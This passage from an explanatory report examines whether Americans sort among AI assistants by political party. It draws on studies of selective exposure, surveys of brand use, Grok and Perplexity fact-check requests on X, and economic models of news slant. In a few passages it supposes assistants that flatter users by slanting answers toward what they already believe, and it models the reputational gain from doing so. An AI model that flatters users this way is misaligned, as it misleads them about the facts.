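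Records of what people actually read show much less division. Andrew Guess's *(Almost) Everything in Moderation* (2021) combined survey answers about people's politics with records of the websites they visited, collected by tracking software they had agreed to install, as the NYU Center for Data Science explains. The paper scored each person's online news diet from left to right and compared the scores of Democrats and Republicans. The two distributions overlapped by nearly 65% in 2015 and by roughly 50% in 2016, a presidential election year. Most people in both parties had fairly moderate diets, about a quarter of which came from mainstream news sites and portals. Many also read little about politics, as Nieman Lab's *Republicans and Democrats read a lot of the same news* (2020) points out.

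Distributions that overlap by 50% can still differ substantially. If both were bell curves with the same spread, the average Democrat and the average Republican would be about 1.3 standard deviations apart. The real distributions are less regular. Guess found that a small group of partisans accounted for a disproportionate share of the traffic to slanted sites, while most people stayed near the middle. Similarly, a conservative assistant might attract a devoted group of heavy users but hardly affect where most Republicans take their questions.

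Wittenberg, Baum and colleagues report in *Media Measurement Matters* that tracking studies in Israel, Germany and Spain have also found less division than the idea of echo chambers would suggest. In surveys, American news audiences appear unusually divided, and the tendency to choose like-minded sources appears much weaker in Japan, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom. There is less evidence from outside the United States, however. Mangold and colleagues (2024) criticize browsing studies for mostly examining single countries, usually the United States.

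### Why labels reveal more selectivity than tracking

An experiment with labels measures how much politics affects a choice between sources that are otherwise equal. Tracking measures what people do in practice, when sources also differ in other ways. A small calculation shows that both results can be correct.

In the kind of statistical model that Iyengar and Hahn used, each option has a score, and the chance that someone picks it is e^score divided by the sum of e^score over all the options. To use invented numbers again, suppose political agreement adds one point to an assistant's score. If two assistants are otherwise identical, users pick the one that agrees with them 73% of the time, rather than 50%. Now suppose the user already has the other assistant, and that familiarity, saved conversations and convenience add three points to its score. Users then pick the new assistant that agrees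 with them only 12% of the time, compared with 5% if it had no political advantage. The same political preference changes 23 choices in 100 in the first case and only 7 in 100 in the second.

Experiments also offer political options to people who might never have looked for them. Participants who must choose between Fox and CNN, for example, cannot watch a cooking show instead. Choosing between labels is also an easy way to express an identity. Wittenberg and colleagues warn that people may say they prefer a partisan outlet they seldom visit, and that surveys generally offer short lists of sources and depend on imperfect memory.

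Tracking is limited too, because it misses television and radio and because researchers usually give a whole website a single political score. Braghieri, Eichmeyer and colleagues (2025), in *Article-Level Slant and Polarization of News Consumption on Social Media*, used a language model to score individual articles from the top 100 American outlets in 2019. They found that the articles Republicans and Democrats read on Facebook differed considerably in slant, and an important reason was that even within the same outlet, people chose articles that matched their views. Data on which assistant people use would miss even more of these differences, because each user's questions determine what the assistant writes.

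### What people ask ChatGPT, and how they react

Selective exposure could begin with the question a person asks an assistant. *In Search of Vivid Deliberation or Reinforcing Echo?*, a project of three online studies, first examined the prompts that two samples of 508 and 533 participants wrote to ChatGPT on political topics. The researchers found limited evidence that people used their prompts to seek agreement and no evidence that they avoided disagreement.

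Reactions to the answers were more partisan. In the next study, 970 participants saw ChatGPT responses that agreed with their views, disagreed with them or balanced both sides. They rated the disagreeing responses as least credible and became more likely to look for agreeing information afterward. In the last study, 495 participants saw previews of arguments from ChatGPT and selected more arguments that agreed with their views than arguments that disagreed.

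The prompts and the reactions don't conflict if being challenged leads people to look for support. Hart and colleagues describe an older experiment in which participants decided whether to extend a store manager's contract. Those who then read information against their decision preferred supportive material more strongly than those who had read information in its favor. A user may likewise ask ChatGPT an open question about immigration, dislike the answer, and only then look for one they like better.

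A user who wants a better answer can ask ChatGPT for the other side's arguments or challenge the evidence without switching assistants. The rise in agreement-seeking therefore fits one assistant accommodating its users at least as well as it fits users sorting across brands. Low credibility is the more worrying result for companies that want to keep users from both parties, because it might eventually lead a user to leave.

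People can also write one-sided prompts without meaning to seek agreement. *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating* (Leung and Urminsky, 2025) found that people's existing beliefs shaped what they typed into Google, ChatGPT and Microsoft's AI-powered Bing. The project included 21 experiments with nearly 10,000 participants, according to *Scientists show how you’re unknowingly sealing yourself in an information bubble* (Dolan, 2025). Someone who worries about coffee might ask about its dangers, and someone who loves it might ask about its benefits. Each will get a relevant answer that supports what they already thought. Changing the search tools helped more than trying to change users' behavior. For example, an assistant could mention the benefits of coffee to the person who asked about its dangers, without that person having to switch assistants or rephrase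 the question.

The two projects are hard to compare directly because one focused on politics and the other also covered health and finance. People may word a political question more carefully, knowing it is contested. Still, both projects suggest that what users read depends partly on the questions they ask, whichever way the assistant leans.

### AI compared with partisans

Some people may see an assistant as a way to avoid political sources. *Artificial Intelligence Circumvents Identity-Driven Biases in Source Selection* reports that a nationally representative sample of 1,054 American adults preferred AI to human sources for information about political conflicts. In a follow-up, 284 participants did a political fact-checking task with money at stake and could seek help from AI, a supporter of their own party or a supporter of the other party. Although they recognized that the sources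 were equally competent, they preferred AI to the other party's supporter by 0.470 standard deviations (a moderate difference) and to their own party's supporter by 0.230 (a small one).

A further 277 participants did a nonpolitical task, sorting shapes into categories. They still preferred AI to someone from the other party, by 0.191 standard deviations, but no longer preferred it to someone from their own. Laura Globig, who worked on the studies, suggests in an abstract published by Fordham University that people are aware of the biases humans may bring to political questions, even those on their own side. There is less reason to worry about an ally's bias when the question is about shapes. The researchers' statistical model of the decisions was consistent with this explanation. In the model, participants accumulated reasons against the partisan advisers while deciding, rather than favoring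 AI from the start.

If users generally thought this way, an assistant that seemed neutral could compete with an openly friendly one. Zoizner and colleagues got a much less favorable result. In September 2024, they showed 2,011 Americans five pairs of mock Facebook posts, each with a news headline. The posts came from Fox News, MSNBC, CBS News or a fictitious outlet called "AI News". The researchers told participants that "AI News" published stories "generated entirely by AI, without any human intervention". They also varied the named author, the headline's political slant, the issue and the number of likes and comments. This design, called a conjoint experiment, lets researchers estimate the effect of each feature separately.

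Half the participants picked the more trustworthy post in each pair, and the other half picked the one they would rather read.

| Source of the post | Chosen as more trustworthy | Chosen to read |
|---|---|---|
| Outlet on the participant's side | 64% | 58% |
| "AI News" | 41% | 45% |
| Outlet on the other side | 40% | 42% |

Each choice was between two posts, so a source that had no effect would score 50%. AI News did about as badly as an outlet from the opposing political side. Part of the advantage of politically aligned outlets came from their headlines, because the researchers never paired Fox with a pro-Democratic headline or MSNBC with a pro-Republican one. With the other features held constant, an aligned outlet still beat AI News by 15 percentage points on trust and 8 on willingness to read. The pattern held for both divisive issues such as abortion and less divisive ones such as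 infrastructure, even among people who said they trusted AI in general.

Participants also preferred human journalists to AI as authors. They were 11 percentage points less likely to choose a post as the one they trusted more when it was labeled as AI-generated than when it named a human journalist, and 10 points less likely to choose it as the one they would rather read. When an outlet that shared their politics disclosed that AI had written a story, participants still trusted the outlet but no longer preferred to read it.

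### Reconciling the results

The fact-checking experiment rewarded correct answers. Hart and colleagues would expect this to weaken people's preference for information they agree with, since people consider information more evenly when they need it to do a task well. Choosing a news story to read carries no such reward, and people may want a good story, a human voice or the pleasure of seeing their side do well. Someone may welcome AI for looking up a candidate's voting record and still prefer a human columnist on what the votes meant.

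The sources competing with AI also differed. An individual Republican or Democrat has no special training in checking facts, whereas Fox and MSNBC employ professional journalists and have reputations that their audiences know. People may prefer AI to a partisan stranger but prefer their favorite newsroom to AI. The conjoint experiment also made people choose between two posts, so the low score for AI News means that they preferred the alternatives, and they might still be willing to read it.

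The results may also depend on what participants understood by "AI". An adviser that helps with a question resembles an ordinary assistant, while a news organization with no human staff sounds like a cheap replacement for journalists, and people may fear errors or manipulation. Moon and Kahlor (2025), in *Fact-checking in the age of AI*, give another reason to think the role matters. They found that labeling the source of a fact-check as AI had an important influence on how people evaluated it, and they see AI's apparent impartiality as a possible way around distrust of human fact-checkers.

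These explanations are plausible, but no experiment has varied the task, the label and the competing sources together. A direct test would offer people the same AI adviser for both a fact-check and a news story, alongside both partisan strangers and established outlets.

The appeal of AI as a neutral party may also be temporary. In both experiments the AI had no political label. The warnings about ChatGPT that DiGiuseppe and Robison tested show how easily this can change. If politicians attach a party label to each assistant, people may start to treat them like partisan advisers.

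### From agreeable content to an agreeable assistant

Most of the evidence for selective exposure concerns articles, arguments and news outlets. Concluding from it that users will sort among AI assistants requires several further inferences, some of them weak.

To choose an assistant for its politics, a user has to know which one agrees with them. Fox and NPR have had decades to acquire political reputations, but a user who has tried only ChatGPT may not know how Gemini or Claude would answer the same question. The user also has to want agreement from the product as a whole. A person can pick congenial arguments from ChatGPT's previews, as participants in the three-study project did, and not mind that ChatGPT also offers opposing ones. Unlike a newspaper, which prints a fixed set of articles each day, an assistant can argue either side on request.

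Garrett's results suggest that people mainly want their own side represented and tolerate the other side's presence fairly well. Compared with a story that readers expect to support their view strongly and hardly challenge it (scores of 8 for support and 2 for challenge), the odds that they would pick a story that strongly does both (8 on each scale) are about 30% lower. For a story that challenges them strongly and offers little support, the odds are about 84% lower. If users choose assistants in the same way, a balanced assistant would lose few users to a flattering one, but an assistant that left out a user's side would lose many. The estimates come from people picking news stories in 2005, so they can only suggest what users of assistants would do.

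Garrett also foresaw two developments that would change this pattern. If people had to choose between a source that almost always supported them and one that almost always challenged them, they would probably take the supportive one. And a service that guessed its users' politics and left out opposing views could isolate people who had no wish to avoid those views. Even a mild preference for agreement can therefore have large effects on sorting if companies offer only one-sided products, or if a product acts on that preference without asking.

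No published experiment appears to have let people choose a general-purpose assistant from options labeled liberal, conservative and neutral. The closest is the fact-checking study in which most liberals and most conservatives picked a bot that shared their politics. But people make a much smaller commitment when they pick a bot to check a claim than when they replace an assistant they use for work and shopping. A neutral option might do well, since members of both parties preferred unslanted answers in blind ratings.

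Researchers could adapt the method used in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), in which participants talked to a chatbot and then said whether they wanted the same one or a different one for a future conversation. They knew the chatbots might differ in style, but not which model or instructions each one used, and the choice took effect for a randomly selected 1% of participants. A political version could add labels, include ordinary tasks such as planning a trip, and let people keep the assistant they already use. If conservatives then chose a conservative assistant to discuss the death penalty but kept their usual one to plan the trip, they would be switching assistants for political questions rather than moving to a conservative assistant for everything.

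## Who uses which assistant

Until someone runs such an experiment, the best evidence of partisan sorting is which assistants people already use. A survey can measure sorting at one point in time by asking people which assistants they use and which party they support, but few published surveys report the two answers together. Those that come close to doing so suggest that Republicans and Democrats mostly use the same assistants, with Grok the most likely exception.

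### Party gaps that politics may not cause

Suppose a survey found that two-thirds of an assistant's users were Republicans. They might like its answers, or they might like the company or its owner. The assistant might also appeal to men, or to people in certain jobs, who are more often Republican for other reasons. Making the answers more neutral would probably change the mix of users only if the answers had attracted the Republicans.

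Differences in education and jobs can by themselves produce a party gap in AI use. *The Politics of AI* (Bloom and Makridis, 2026) uses a Gallup panel that covered 17,369 people in 2024 and 2025 to measure how often Americans use AI at work. It counts independents with the party they had most recently named and leaves out anyone who had only ever been independent. In the second quarter of 2024, 13.2% of Democrats and 9.6% of Republicans used AI at work at least a few times a week. By the end of 2025, the figures were 27.8% and 22.5%.

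Democrats in the panel were also much more likely to have a college degree (57%, compared with 30% of Republicans). If 36% of graduates and 16% of other workers used AI this often, whatever their party (both rates are invented for illustration), the panel's education figures would imply that 27% of Democrats and 22% of Republicans were frequent users. That is almost exactly the gap at the end of 2025.

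The real data show much the same pattern. Democrats use AI more at work because of the work they do. In an updated version with figures for early 2026, when the gap was 30.1% to 25%, Bloom and Makridis report that it became statistically insignificant once they accounted for education, and reversed when they also compared people in the same occupations and industries.

The study covers AI use of any kind, not particular brands, but a brand can develop a party gap in the same way. Two Pew Research Center charts from the February 2026 survey by Gottfried and colleagues break down the use of each brand by age and sex: *ChatGPT tops the list of chatbots Americans use, across age groups* (2026) and *Men are more likely than women to report using Gemini* (2026).

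| Assistant | All adults | Ages 18–29 | Ages 65+ | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 44% | 61% | 19% | 44% | 44% |
| Gemini | 24% | 30% | 11% | 29% | 20% |
| Copilot | 17% | 17% | 10% | 22% | 13% |
| Grok | 8% | 9% | 3% | 11% | 4% |
| Claude | 6% | 10% | 1% | 9% | 4% |

Men are nearly three times as likely as women to use Grok. In the Gallup panel of workers, 60% of Republicans and 46% of Democrats were men. If only sex affected Grok use, about 8% of Republicans and 7% of Democrats would use it. Sex alone would not explain a much larger gap. Claude's users are also mostly men, which should tilt them slightly toward Republicans, but they are young, which should tilt them toward Democrats.

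The mix of users can also change quickly. Morning Consult's *Grok's Awareness Is Rising Fast, But Conversion Is Not* (2026) reports that between January and May 2026, Grok's active use rose by 4 percentage points among people without a college degree and fell by 4 points among those with a bachelor's degree. Since Republicans are less likely to have degrees, this probably made Grok's users more Republican, even if nobody chose it for its politics. Some users may have chosen it for that reason, but a survey would need to record both education and party to find out.

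### What surveys show about party and brand

Democrats and Republicans use chatbots about equally. Pew found nearly identical shares in February, and Verasight's *2025 August AI Survey* (2025), which questioned 1,519 adults that September, found that 60% of Democrats and 58% of Republicans had asked a chatbot a question in the past month. In Britain, City AM's *Labour voters lead AI adoption as public remains split on impact* reports that Labour supporters are more likely to use AI tools than supporters of any other major party. Use is also higher among people under 35 (82%, compared with 66% of all voters), so age may explain part of that difference.

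Figures for individual brands are much harder to find. A consumer survey by EMI (2025) found that 56% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats had used ChatGPT in the past 30 days. Gemini was also popular with Republicans, at 43%. If Republicans were avoiding ChatGPT because they see a left slant in its answers, its use should be higher among Democrats.

This evidence is weak because EMI gives no sample size and recruited respondents through several commercial panels that differed widely in ChatGPT use, from 36% in one to 71% in another. A 5-point gap between the parties could easily come from the way EMI combined the panels. EMI also gives no party figures for Grok or Claude, each of which 8% of its respondents had used.

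Data on users' party affiliation would be most useful for Grok and Claude, because their companies have the clearest political associations. But the two have so few users that ordinary polls provide little information about them. In a March survey by Ipsos (2026) and the research group Epoch AI, 5% of 2,021 adults said they had used Grok in the past week and 3% said they had used Claude. Ipsos did not report how its 91 Grok users had accessed the product because it considered the group too small. The groups were also small in Verasight's *ChatGPT is the AI tool most Americans plan to use next month* (2025), in which 7% of 1,509 adults planned to use Grok and 4% planned to use Claude.

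Pew's February survey is large enough to compare which assistants Republicans and Democrats use. Pew asked all 2,297 Republicans and 2,618 Democrats in the sample about seven brands. Judging by the margins of error, the survey could detect a difference of about 2 percentage points between the parties in their use of Grok. The data for this comparison in early 2026 therefore already exist, but the report by Gottfried and colleagues discusses brands by age and sex, and discusses party only for chatbot use as a whole.

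### Grok and Perplexity on X

The clearest sign of sorting comes from X (formerly Twitter), where users can reply to a post, tag an AI assistant and get a public answer about whether the post is true. Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026), in *@Grok Is This True?*, examined 1,671,841 such requests in English, made from February to September 2025 to Grok and to Perplexity, an assistant specializing in web search. People who asked Grok were much more likely to be Republican than Democratic, while people who asked Perplexity were more likely to be Democratic. Wack and Warren (2026), in *Fact-check?*, cite a later count of 1,555,275 requests with the same pattern.

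Both assistants were available on X, so the makeup of X's users cannot explain why the two attracted users from different parties. Grok's verdicts don't obviously explain its appeal to Republicans either. *@Grok Is This True?* reports that both assistants were more likely to rate a post as inaccurate if it came from a Republican-leaning account.

Grok's name and owner seem to be a more likely cause. The same researchers ran an experiment in which 1,592 Americans read fact-checks by the two assistants. When participants knew which model had written the fact-check, their responses divided along party lines for Grok but not for Perplexity. The experiment supports this explanation but doesn't prove it, because it measured reactions to an answer, while the records from X show which assistant people chose to ask.

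These requests are not a reliable count of who uses which assistant. Tagging Grok under a post takes a few seconds, and someone who does it may never use Grok again. Some people tag it to embarrass the person who wrote the post. Wack and Warren used a language model to judge the sincerity of a separate collection of 47,899 requests to Grok from early 2026, and it classified 24.4% as rhetorical or as containing no question. People who argue with strangers on X are also unusual, and a Democrat who asks Perplexity there may use ChatGPT for everything else.

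### How divided the market is as a whole

A small brand can draw its users overwhelmingly from one party without dividing the public much. The economists Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro dealt with this problem for news audiences in *Ideological Segregation Online and Offline* (2011) by using an isolation index. They calculated the conservative share of the audience at the outlets each person used, averaged these shares separately for conservatives and liberals, and subtracted the liberals' average from the conservatives'. The index is 0 if both sides use the same outlets in the same proportions, and 100 percentage points if they have no outlets in common.

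In an invented example of how this works for assistants, we record which assistant each of 100 Democrats and 100 Republicans mainly uses.

| Assistant | Democrats | Republicans | Republican share of its users |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 60 | 55 | 47.8% |
| Gemini | 30 | 30 | 50.0% |
| Claude | 8 | 3 | 27.3% |
| Grok | 2 | 12 | 85.7% |

For the average Republican, the Republican share of fellow users is 0.55 × 47.8 + 0.30 × 50.0 + 0.03 × 27.3 + 0.12 × 85.7, or 52.4%. For the average Democrat, it is 0.60 × 47.8 + 0.30 × 50.0 + 0.08 × 27.3 + 0.02 × 85.7, or 47.6%. The isolation index is the difference, 4.8 percentage points. Republicans make up 86% of Grok's users, even though 88% of Republicans mainly use another assistant.

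Gentzkow and Shapiro put the index for online news at 7.5 points. The audience of the average conservative's online news sources was 60.6% conservative, compared with 53.1% for the average liberal's. The index was 1.8 for broadcast television news, 3.3 for cable and 10.4 for national newspapers, all well below the 18.7 they estimated for contact between neighbors. Their data are from before 2010, and people's news habits have changed since, so the figures are useful mainly as a scale. On that scale, the invented market for assistants falls between cable and online news.

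The index for assistants is unknown, but the Ipsos survey allows a rough estimate of how high it could go if only the small brands' users sorted by party. Grok accounted for about 6% of all the brand uses that respondents reported, and Claude for just under 4%. If every Grok user were a Republican, every Claude user were a Democrat, and the other brands' users were evenly split, the index would be between 9 and 10 points, still slightly below the old figure for national newspapers.

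The index would be much higher only if one of the big brands lost many of its users from one party. In the invented example, if another 18 of the 100 Republicans left ChatGPT for Grok, the index would rise from about 5 points to 16. Changes in who uses ChatGPT and Gemini are therefore more important to watch than the party makeup of Grok's users.

Like any figure on who uses which brand, the index cannot detect accommodation.

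### The company's reputation

People may choose or avoid an assistant because of their opinion of the company that makes it. In the Axios Harris Poll 100, which ranks the reputations of the most visible brands in the United States, OpenAI's 2024 score was 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats. Axios reported in 2026 that the gap had grown to 12 points. Gaps also widened for Nvidia, Meta and X. Anthropic, which makes Claude, had a gap of 1 point and ranked 15th overall, while OpenAI ranked 68th.

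Republicans and Democrats may therefore have different reasons to leave ChatGPT. In blind ratings by Westwood, Grimmer and Hall, Republicans saw a left slant in the answers of OpenAI's models, which gives them a reason to leave. OpenAI's reputation increasingly gives Democrats a reason to leave too. If similar numbers left on each side, the party makeup of ChatGPT's users would hardly change, and surveys would miss much of the politically motivated switching.

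Much of the change in reputation applies to the whole industry. Gottfried and colleagues found that 65% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans lack confidence that American companies will develop AI responsibly. Two years earlier, the parties did not differ meaningfully. Even so, Democrats are as likely as Republicans to use chatbots.

Outside the United States, an assistant's reputation may suffer for reasons other than partisanship. YouGov asks British adults whether their impression of a brand is positive or negative and scores the results from −100 to 100. Grok scores −22.4, while the average for AI companies is −1.2. YouGov mentions Musk's ownership and controversies over deepfakes and racist and antisemitic content. It does not break the scores down by party, so it is unclear whether Grok is unpopular with British voters in general or mainly with those on the left.

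#### QuitGPT

The left-wing QuitGPT campaign would make ChatGPT's users more Republican if it succeeded, but few people have a subscription to cancel. In the Ipsos survey, 4% of adults paid for ChatGPT themselves, and another 3% had a subscription through an employer or school. If half of those who pay for it themselves were Democrats and all of them canceled, that would be only 2% of adults, and many of them might keep using the free version.

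A boycott on that scale could still cost OpenAI a lot of money, since it would lose half its individual subscribers in this example. But the boycott would do much less to sort the public across assistants by political leaning. No published count appears to show how many of the campaign's supporters stopped using ChatGPT, which party they belonged to or what they used instead.

#### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

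Early in 2026, Anthropic angered the Trump administration by refusing to remove safeguards that prevent the use of its technology for mass domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons. If users chose assistants by politics, Democrats should have moved to Claude after the dispute and Republicans should have avoided it.

Awareness of Claude did rise at about that time, by 13 points between January and May, according to Morning Consult. Morning Consult's *Our Best Intel* reports that active use of Claude rose by 5 points among people aged 45 to 64. Among people earning at least $100,000, use of ChatGPT fell from about 68% to 63% and use of Grok from about 17% to 11%, while use of Claude and Gemini rose.

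Democrats angry at the administration could have produced this pattern, but so could high earners who wanted a better assistant for work. Copilot also lost about 4 points among high earners and Gemini gained 4, although the dispute involved neither of them. Telling these explanations apart would require figures by party. The 1-point gap in Anthropic's reputation, in a poll published after the dispute began, suggests that the dispute had not turned Republicans in general against the brand. Many of them may not have heard of Anthropic.

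### A comparison with social networks

A change of owner can alter how Republicans and Democrats see a product, as it did with Twitter, which Musk bought in 2022 and later renamed X. Pew Research Center's *Republicans and Democrats on X differ over the site's politics* reports that the share of Republican users who say the platform is good for American democracy has risen steeply since 2021, while the share among Democratic users has fallen. Some people on the left moved to Bluesky, a similar network. Trump's supporters already had their own network, Truth Social, which his media company launched earlier in 2022.

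Bluesky and Truth Social each attract mostly one side, but each reaches only a few percent of American adults. Most people in both parties use the same large networks. In Verasight's September 2025 survey, 94% of Democrats and 89% of Republicans used YouTube, and 66% of Democrats and 76% of Republicans used Facebook. The isolation index for the ten networks in that survey other than X is only about 0.4 points, counting each network a person uses as one use. X is excluded because Verasight's party figures for it are identical to its education figures, which is probably a mistake. People on these networks may still see very different posts, because each user follows different accounts.

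Users may sort by politics less with assistants than they did with X. People on X encounter each other, so someone who finds the other users hostile has a reason to leave even if the software works perfectly. ChatGPT's users don't encounter each other there. Politics also makes up a larger share of social media than of conversations with assistants. According to *Mapping America’s Political Conversations with Claude*, Facebook executives used to say that political content made up about 6% of what users saw, while politics makes up about half a percent of conversations with Claude in the United States.

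Leaving an assistant is easier than leaving a social network in one respect. A social network is of little use to someone whose friends are elsewhere, so people tend to stay until others are ready to move too. An assistant works just as well if none of the user's friends have it, so users can leave one at a time, but their leaving does not make it less useful to those who remain. If sorting happens, it is therefore more likely to be gradual than sudden.

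Grok is a partial exception because X includes it. Democrats who leave X lose their most likely place to come across Grok, and Republicans who stay see other people using it every day. The Republican share of Grok's users could grow this way without anyone comparing assistants.

### What keeps users where they are

Many people never choose an assistant at all. In the Ipsos survey, 47% of those who had used Gemini in the past week had seen an AI answer at the top of ordinary Google search results, while 39% had gone to Gemini's own site or app. Of those who had used Copilot, 61% had done so inside another Microsoft product, such as Word or Excel. For Meta AI, 55% had used it inside WhatsApp, Instagram, Facebook or Messenger, and only 21% had gone to its own site or app. (Respondents could give more than one answer.)

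Meta AI may draw a fairly balanced set of users from Meta's other products, because Facebook is more popular with Republicans and WhatsApp with Democrats. Google's search engine reaches nearly everyone. As long as these companies show their assistants to people who came for something else, a conservative who dislikes Gemini's politics can avoid it only by ignoring its answers or changing search engines.

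Employers also make the choice for many workers. Among people who had used AI for work in the past week, 33% used a service that their employer paid for or provided, and another 11% used both an employer's service and a personal one. Copilot depends on employers more than its competitors do. About 10% of adults have a Copilot subscription through an employer or school, twice the share who pay for one themselves. Republicans and Democrats in the same office will therefore often have the same assistant.

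Saved memory is another reason to stay. After a year of conversations, ChatGPT may have a record of a user's job, family and writing style, and the user would have to give a new assistant this information again. It is unclear how much this deters people from switching, but it should matter less to light users. In the Ipsos survey, 34% of people who had used AI in the past week had used it on only one day, and 62% had done no more than one or two quick tasks on their busiest day. These people would lose little by switching, but they also don't have much reason to look for a better assistant.

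The small amount of political use may matter most in which assistant people choose. In *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude*, politics ranked 66th out of 189 topics in April and May 2026, level with home furnishing. Even in eight states that held primaries in May, its share of conversations rose only from about 0.4% to 0.5%. For someone who has 1,000 conversations a year with an assistant, 5 of them about politics, a politically friendlier assistant that is slightly worse at everything else would be worse in 995. To make up for that, its advantage in each political conversation would have to be 199 times its disadvantage in each of the others.

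The ratio depends heavily on the user. Political questions made up 5% to 18% of the Grok and ChatGPT queries that Nagler examined. For someone who talks about politics in 10% of conversations, the friendlier assistant's advantage in those conversations would need to be only 9 times as large as the other assistant's advantage in the rest. A committed partisan might well feel that strongly. The people most likely to switch completely are therefore those who often discuss politics with an assistant and care deeply about it.

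People could still add a second assistant just for politics. The average AI user in the Ipsos survey had used 1.7 brands in the past week. Adding one would barely change the overall party makeup of each brand's users, but it would split people between assistants on political questions, where the split matters.

A survey would have to ask which assistant people use for political questions to detect this kind of sorting, and few people would have an answer. *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* describes a May poll in which 15% of people planning to vote for Democrats in the congressional elections and 17% of those planning to vote for Republicans said they were likely to use a chatbot to learn about candidates. Verasight's *Views on AI in elections* (2026) found that 63% of Democrats and 59% of Republicans would not be comfortable having a chatbot help them decide how to vote. If 8% of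 adults use chatbots for election information, as Pew found in October, a survey of 5,000 people would include about 400 of them. Researchers would have to divide those 400 by party and by brand, which might leave a few dozen Grok users.

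## Why a seller would slant its product or keep it neutral

Users can only sort among the assistants that companies sell. If no company can make money from a conservative assistant, conservatives who want one won't get one. Economists have studied how newspapers decide whether to slant their coverage. In one of the two best-known explanations of slant, readers enjoy news that agrees with their views. In the other, readers want the truth but can't tell which sources are accurate.

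### Readers who like agreement

*The Market for News* (Mullainathan and Shleifer, 2005) describes two hypothetical newspapers reporting that unemployment has risen from 6.1% to 6.3%. One runs the headline "Recession Fears Grow", quotes a critic of the government and leaves out the earlier rate. The other runs "Turnaround in Sight", quotes an optimistic stock market strategist and gives only the size of the change. Neither prints anything false. In the paper's model, slant is the difference between what the data show and what a newspaper reports, and newspapers create it by leaving out information.

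The model describes a reader with these symbols:

- *d* is what the data show. It averages 0 and has variance *v*. For a political topic, negative numbers can stand for news that favors the left and positive numbers for news that favors the right.
- *s* is the slant the newspaper adds, so the news it reports is *n* = *d* + *s*.
- *b* is what the reader already believes, on the same scale.
- *ū* is what the news is worth to the reader before any deductions, and *P* is its price.
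- *χ* (chi) is how much the reader dislikes slant as such, because it takes effort to work out what really happened.
- *φ* (phi) is how much the reader dislikes news that contradicts their belief.

The reader's satisfaction, or utility, is

U = ū − χs² − φ(n − b)² − P.

To find the slant this reader likes best, replace *n* with *d* + *s* and set the derivative with respect to *s* to zero. This gives χs + φ(d + s − b) = 0, and therefore

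s = φ/(χ + φ) × (b − d).

The reader wants the news moved part of the way from the data toward their belief, or halfway if *χ* and *φ* are equal. A reader who doesn't mind contradiction (*φ* = 0) wants no slant, and if all readers are like that, newspapers report the data as they are.

A reader in the political middle, with a belief of 0, also wants some slant. If the data come out at 0.4, this reader would rather hear 0.2. A seller that serves the middle therefore tones down surprising news in both directions, which makes its reports balanced but inaccurate.

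Competition doesn't reduce slant when all readers share a belief. Two newspapers will both slant toward that belief, exactly as a single newspaper would, and compete only by cutting prices.

### One seller compared with two

Suppose readers' beliefs are spread evenly from −1 to 1. Let *χ* and *φ* both equal 1, as in the paper's example, and let *ū* be 6.5 and *v* be 1, values invented here to calculate prices. Each seller picks a point *B* to slant toward and reports the midpoint between *B* and the data. A reader with belief *b* then loses an average of ½(v + b²) + ½(B − b)² in satisfaction, not counting the price.

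A single seller does best at *B* = 0. The readers hardest to please are those at −1 and 1, who lose 1.5, so the seller can charge 5 and still sell to everyone. (The article's formula for this price has φ² where its appendix implies φ, but the two are equal when φ is 1.)

Two competing sellers choose positions of −1.5 and 1.5, both outside the range of readers' beliefs, and each charges 3. We can see why by holding the right-hand seller at 1.5 and moving the other. The left-hand seller then charges the distance between the two sellers times (1 + *m*/3), where *m* is their midpoint, and gets every reader from −1 to *m*/3.

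| Left seller slants toward | Its price | Rival's price | Its share of readers | Its revenue per reader in the market |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 3.21 | 3.79 | 46% | 1.47 |
| −1.5 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 50% | 1.50 |
| −1 | 2.71 | 2.29 | 54% | 1.47 |
| 0 | 1.88 | 1.13 | 63% | 1.17 |

Moving to the center wins readers, but it makes the two products more alike, so the rival cuts its price and the left-hand seller has to follow. Staying further apart keeps both prices higher, so when the data are exactly 0, the left-hand seller reports −0.75, although even its most left-wing reader would have preferred −0.5. As Mullainathan and Shleifer point out, nobody can therefore infer what readers believe from how slanted their newspapers are.

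Competition in this example lowers the price from 5 to 3 and increases the slant. But it helps someone who reads both newspapers, because each prints the facts the other leaves out. This holds only if the sellers omit facts rather than invent them.

### Readers who want the truth

Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro's *Media Bias and Reputation* (2006) explains slant without assuming that people enjoy being agreed with. Even people who care only about accuracy can come to trust sources that agree with them, like the user in the earlier example who believed that crime had risen. The paper argues that this gives a source that wants to look accurate a reason to tell people what they already expect.

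Suppose, again with invented numbers, that this user is only 60% sure that crime rose and thinks an assistant is equally likely to be excellent (always right) or ordinary (right 70% of the time). If the user expects honest answers, agreement raises their estimate that the assistant is excellent from 50% to 53%, and disagreement lowers it to 47%. So if an ordinary assistant's evidence indicates that crime fell, answering that it rose would leave its seller's reputation 6 points higher than an honest answer would.

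But suppose the official figures come out the next day. A wrong answer proves that the assistant isn't excellent, while a right one raises the user's estimate of the chance that it is excellent to 59%. Given the evidence and the user's starting belief, there is a 61% chance that crime fell, so the honest answer gives the assistant an average reputation of 36%, compared with 23% for the flattering one. In this example, the honest answer is better for the assistant's reputation whenever the chance that the truth comes out is above about one in three.

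A user who suspects flattery will give the seller less credit for agreeing, so in a full solution the seller slants only some of the time. The main prediction is still that slant should be smallest where people soon learn the truth. Competition also tends to reduce slant, because a rival's report may expose a false one. Mullainathan and Shleifer, however, predict that competition increases slant when readers are politically divided.

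### American newspapers as a test

The history of American newspapers can help compare the two explanations, though it also points to a third. In *The Rise of the Fourth Estate*, Gentzkow, Glaeser and Goldin (2006) collected the declared party affiliations of daily newspapers in 152 large cities. In 1870, 11% of these papers called themselves independent. By 1920, 62% did, and they accounted for 73% of circulation. If papers that called themselves "independent-Republican" or "independent-Democratic" are not counted as independent, the 1920 figures are 40% and 44%.

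A newspaper can call itself independent and still be biased, so the researchers also compared coverage of two scandals in Republican administrations. When the Crédit Mobilier bribery story broke in 1872, many Republican papers left out the early reports or denounced them as slander. By the time of the Teapot Dome oil lease scandal in the 1920s, insults had almost disappeared from news stories, but some Republican papers still suppressed the news. Those in Albany, Philadelphia and Waterbury printed nothing about the leases for more than two weeks after the story broke.

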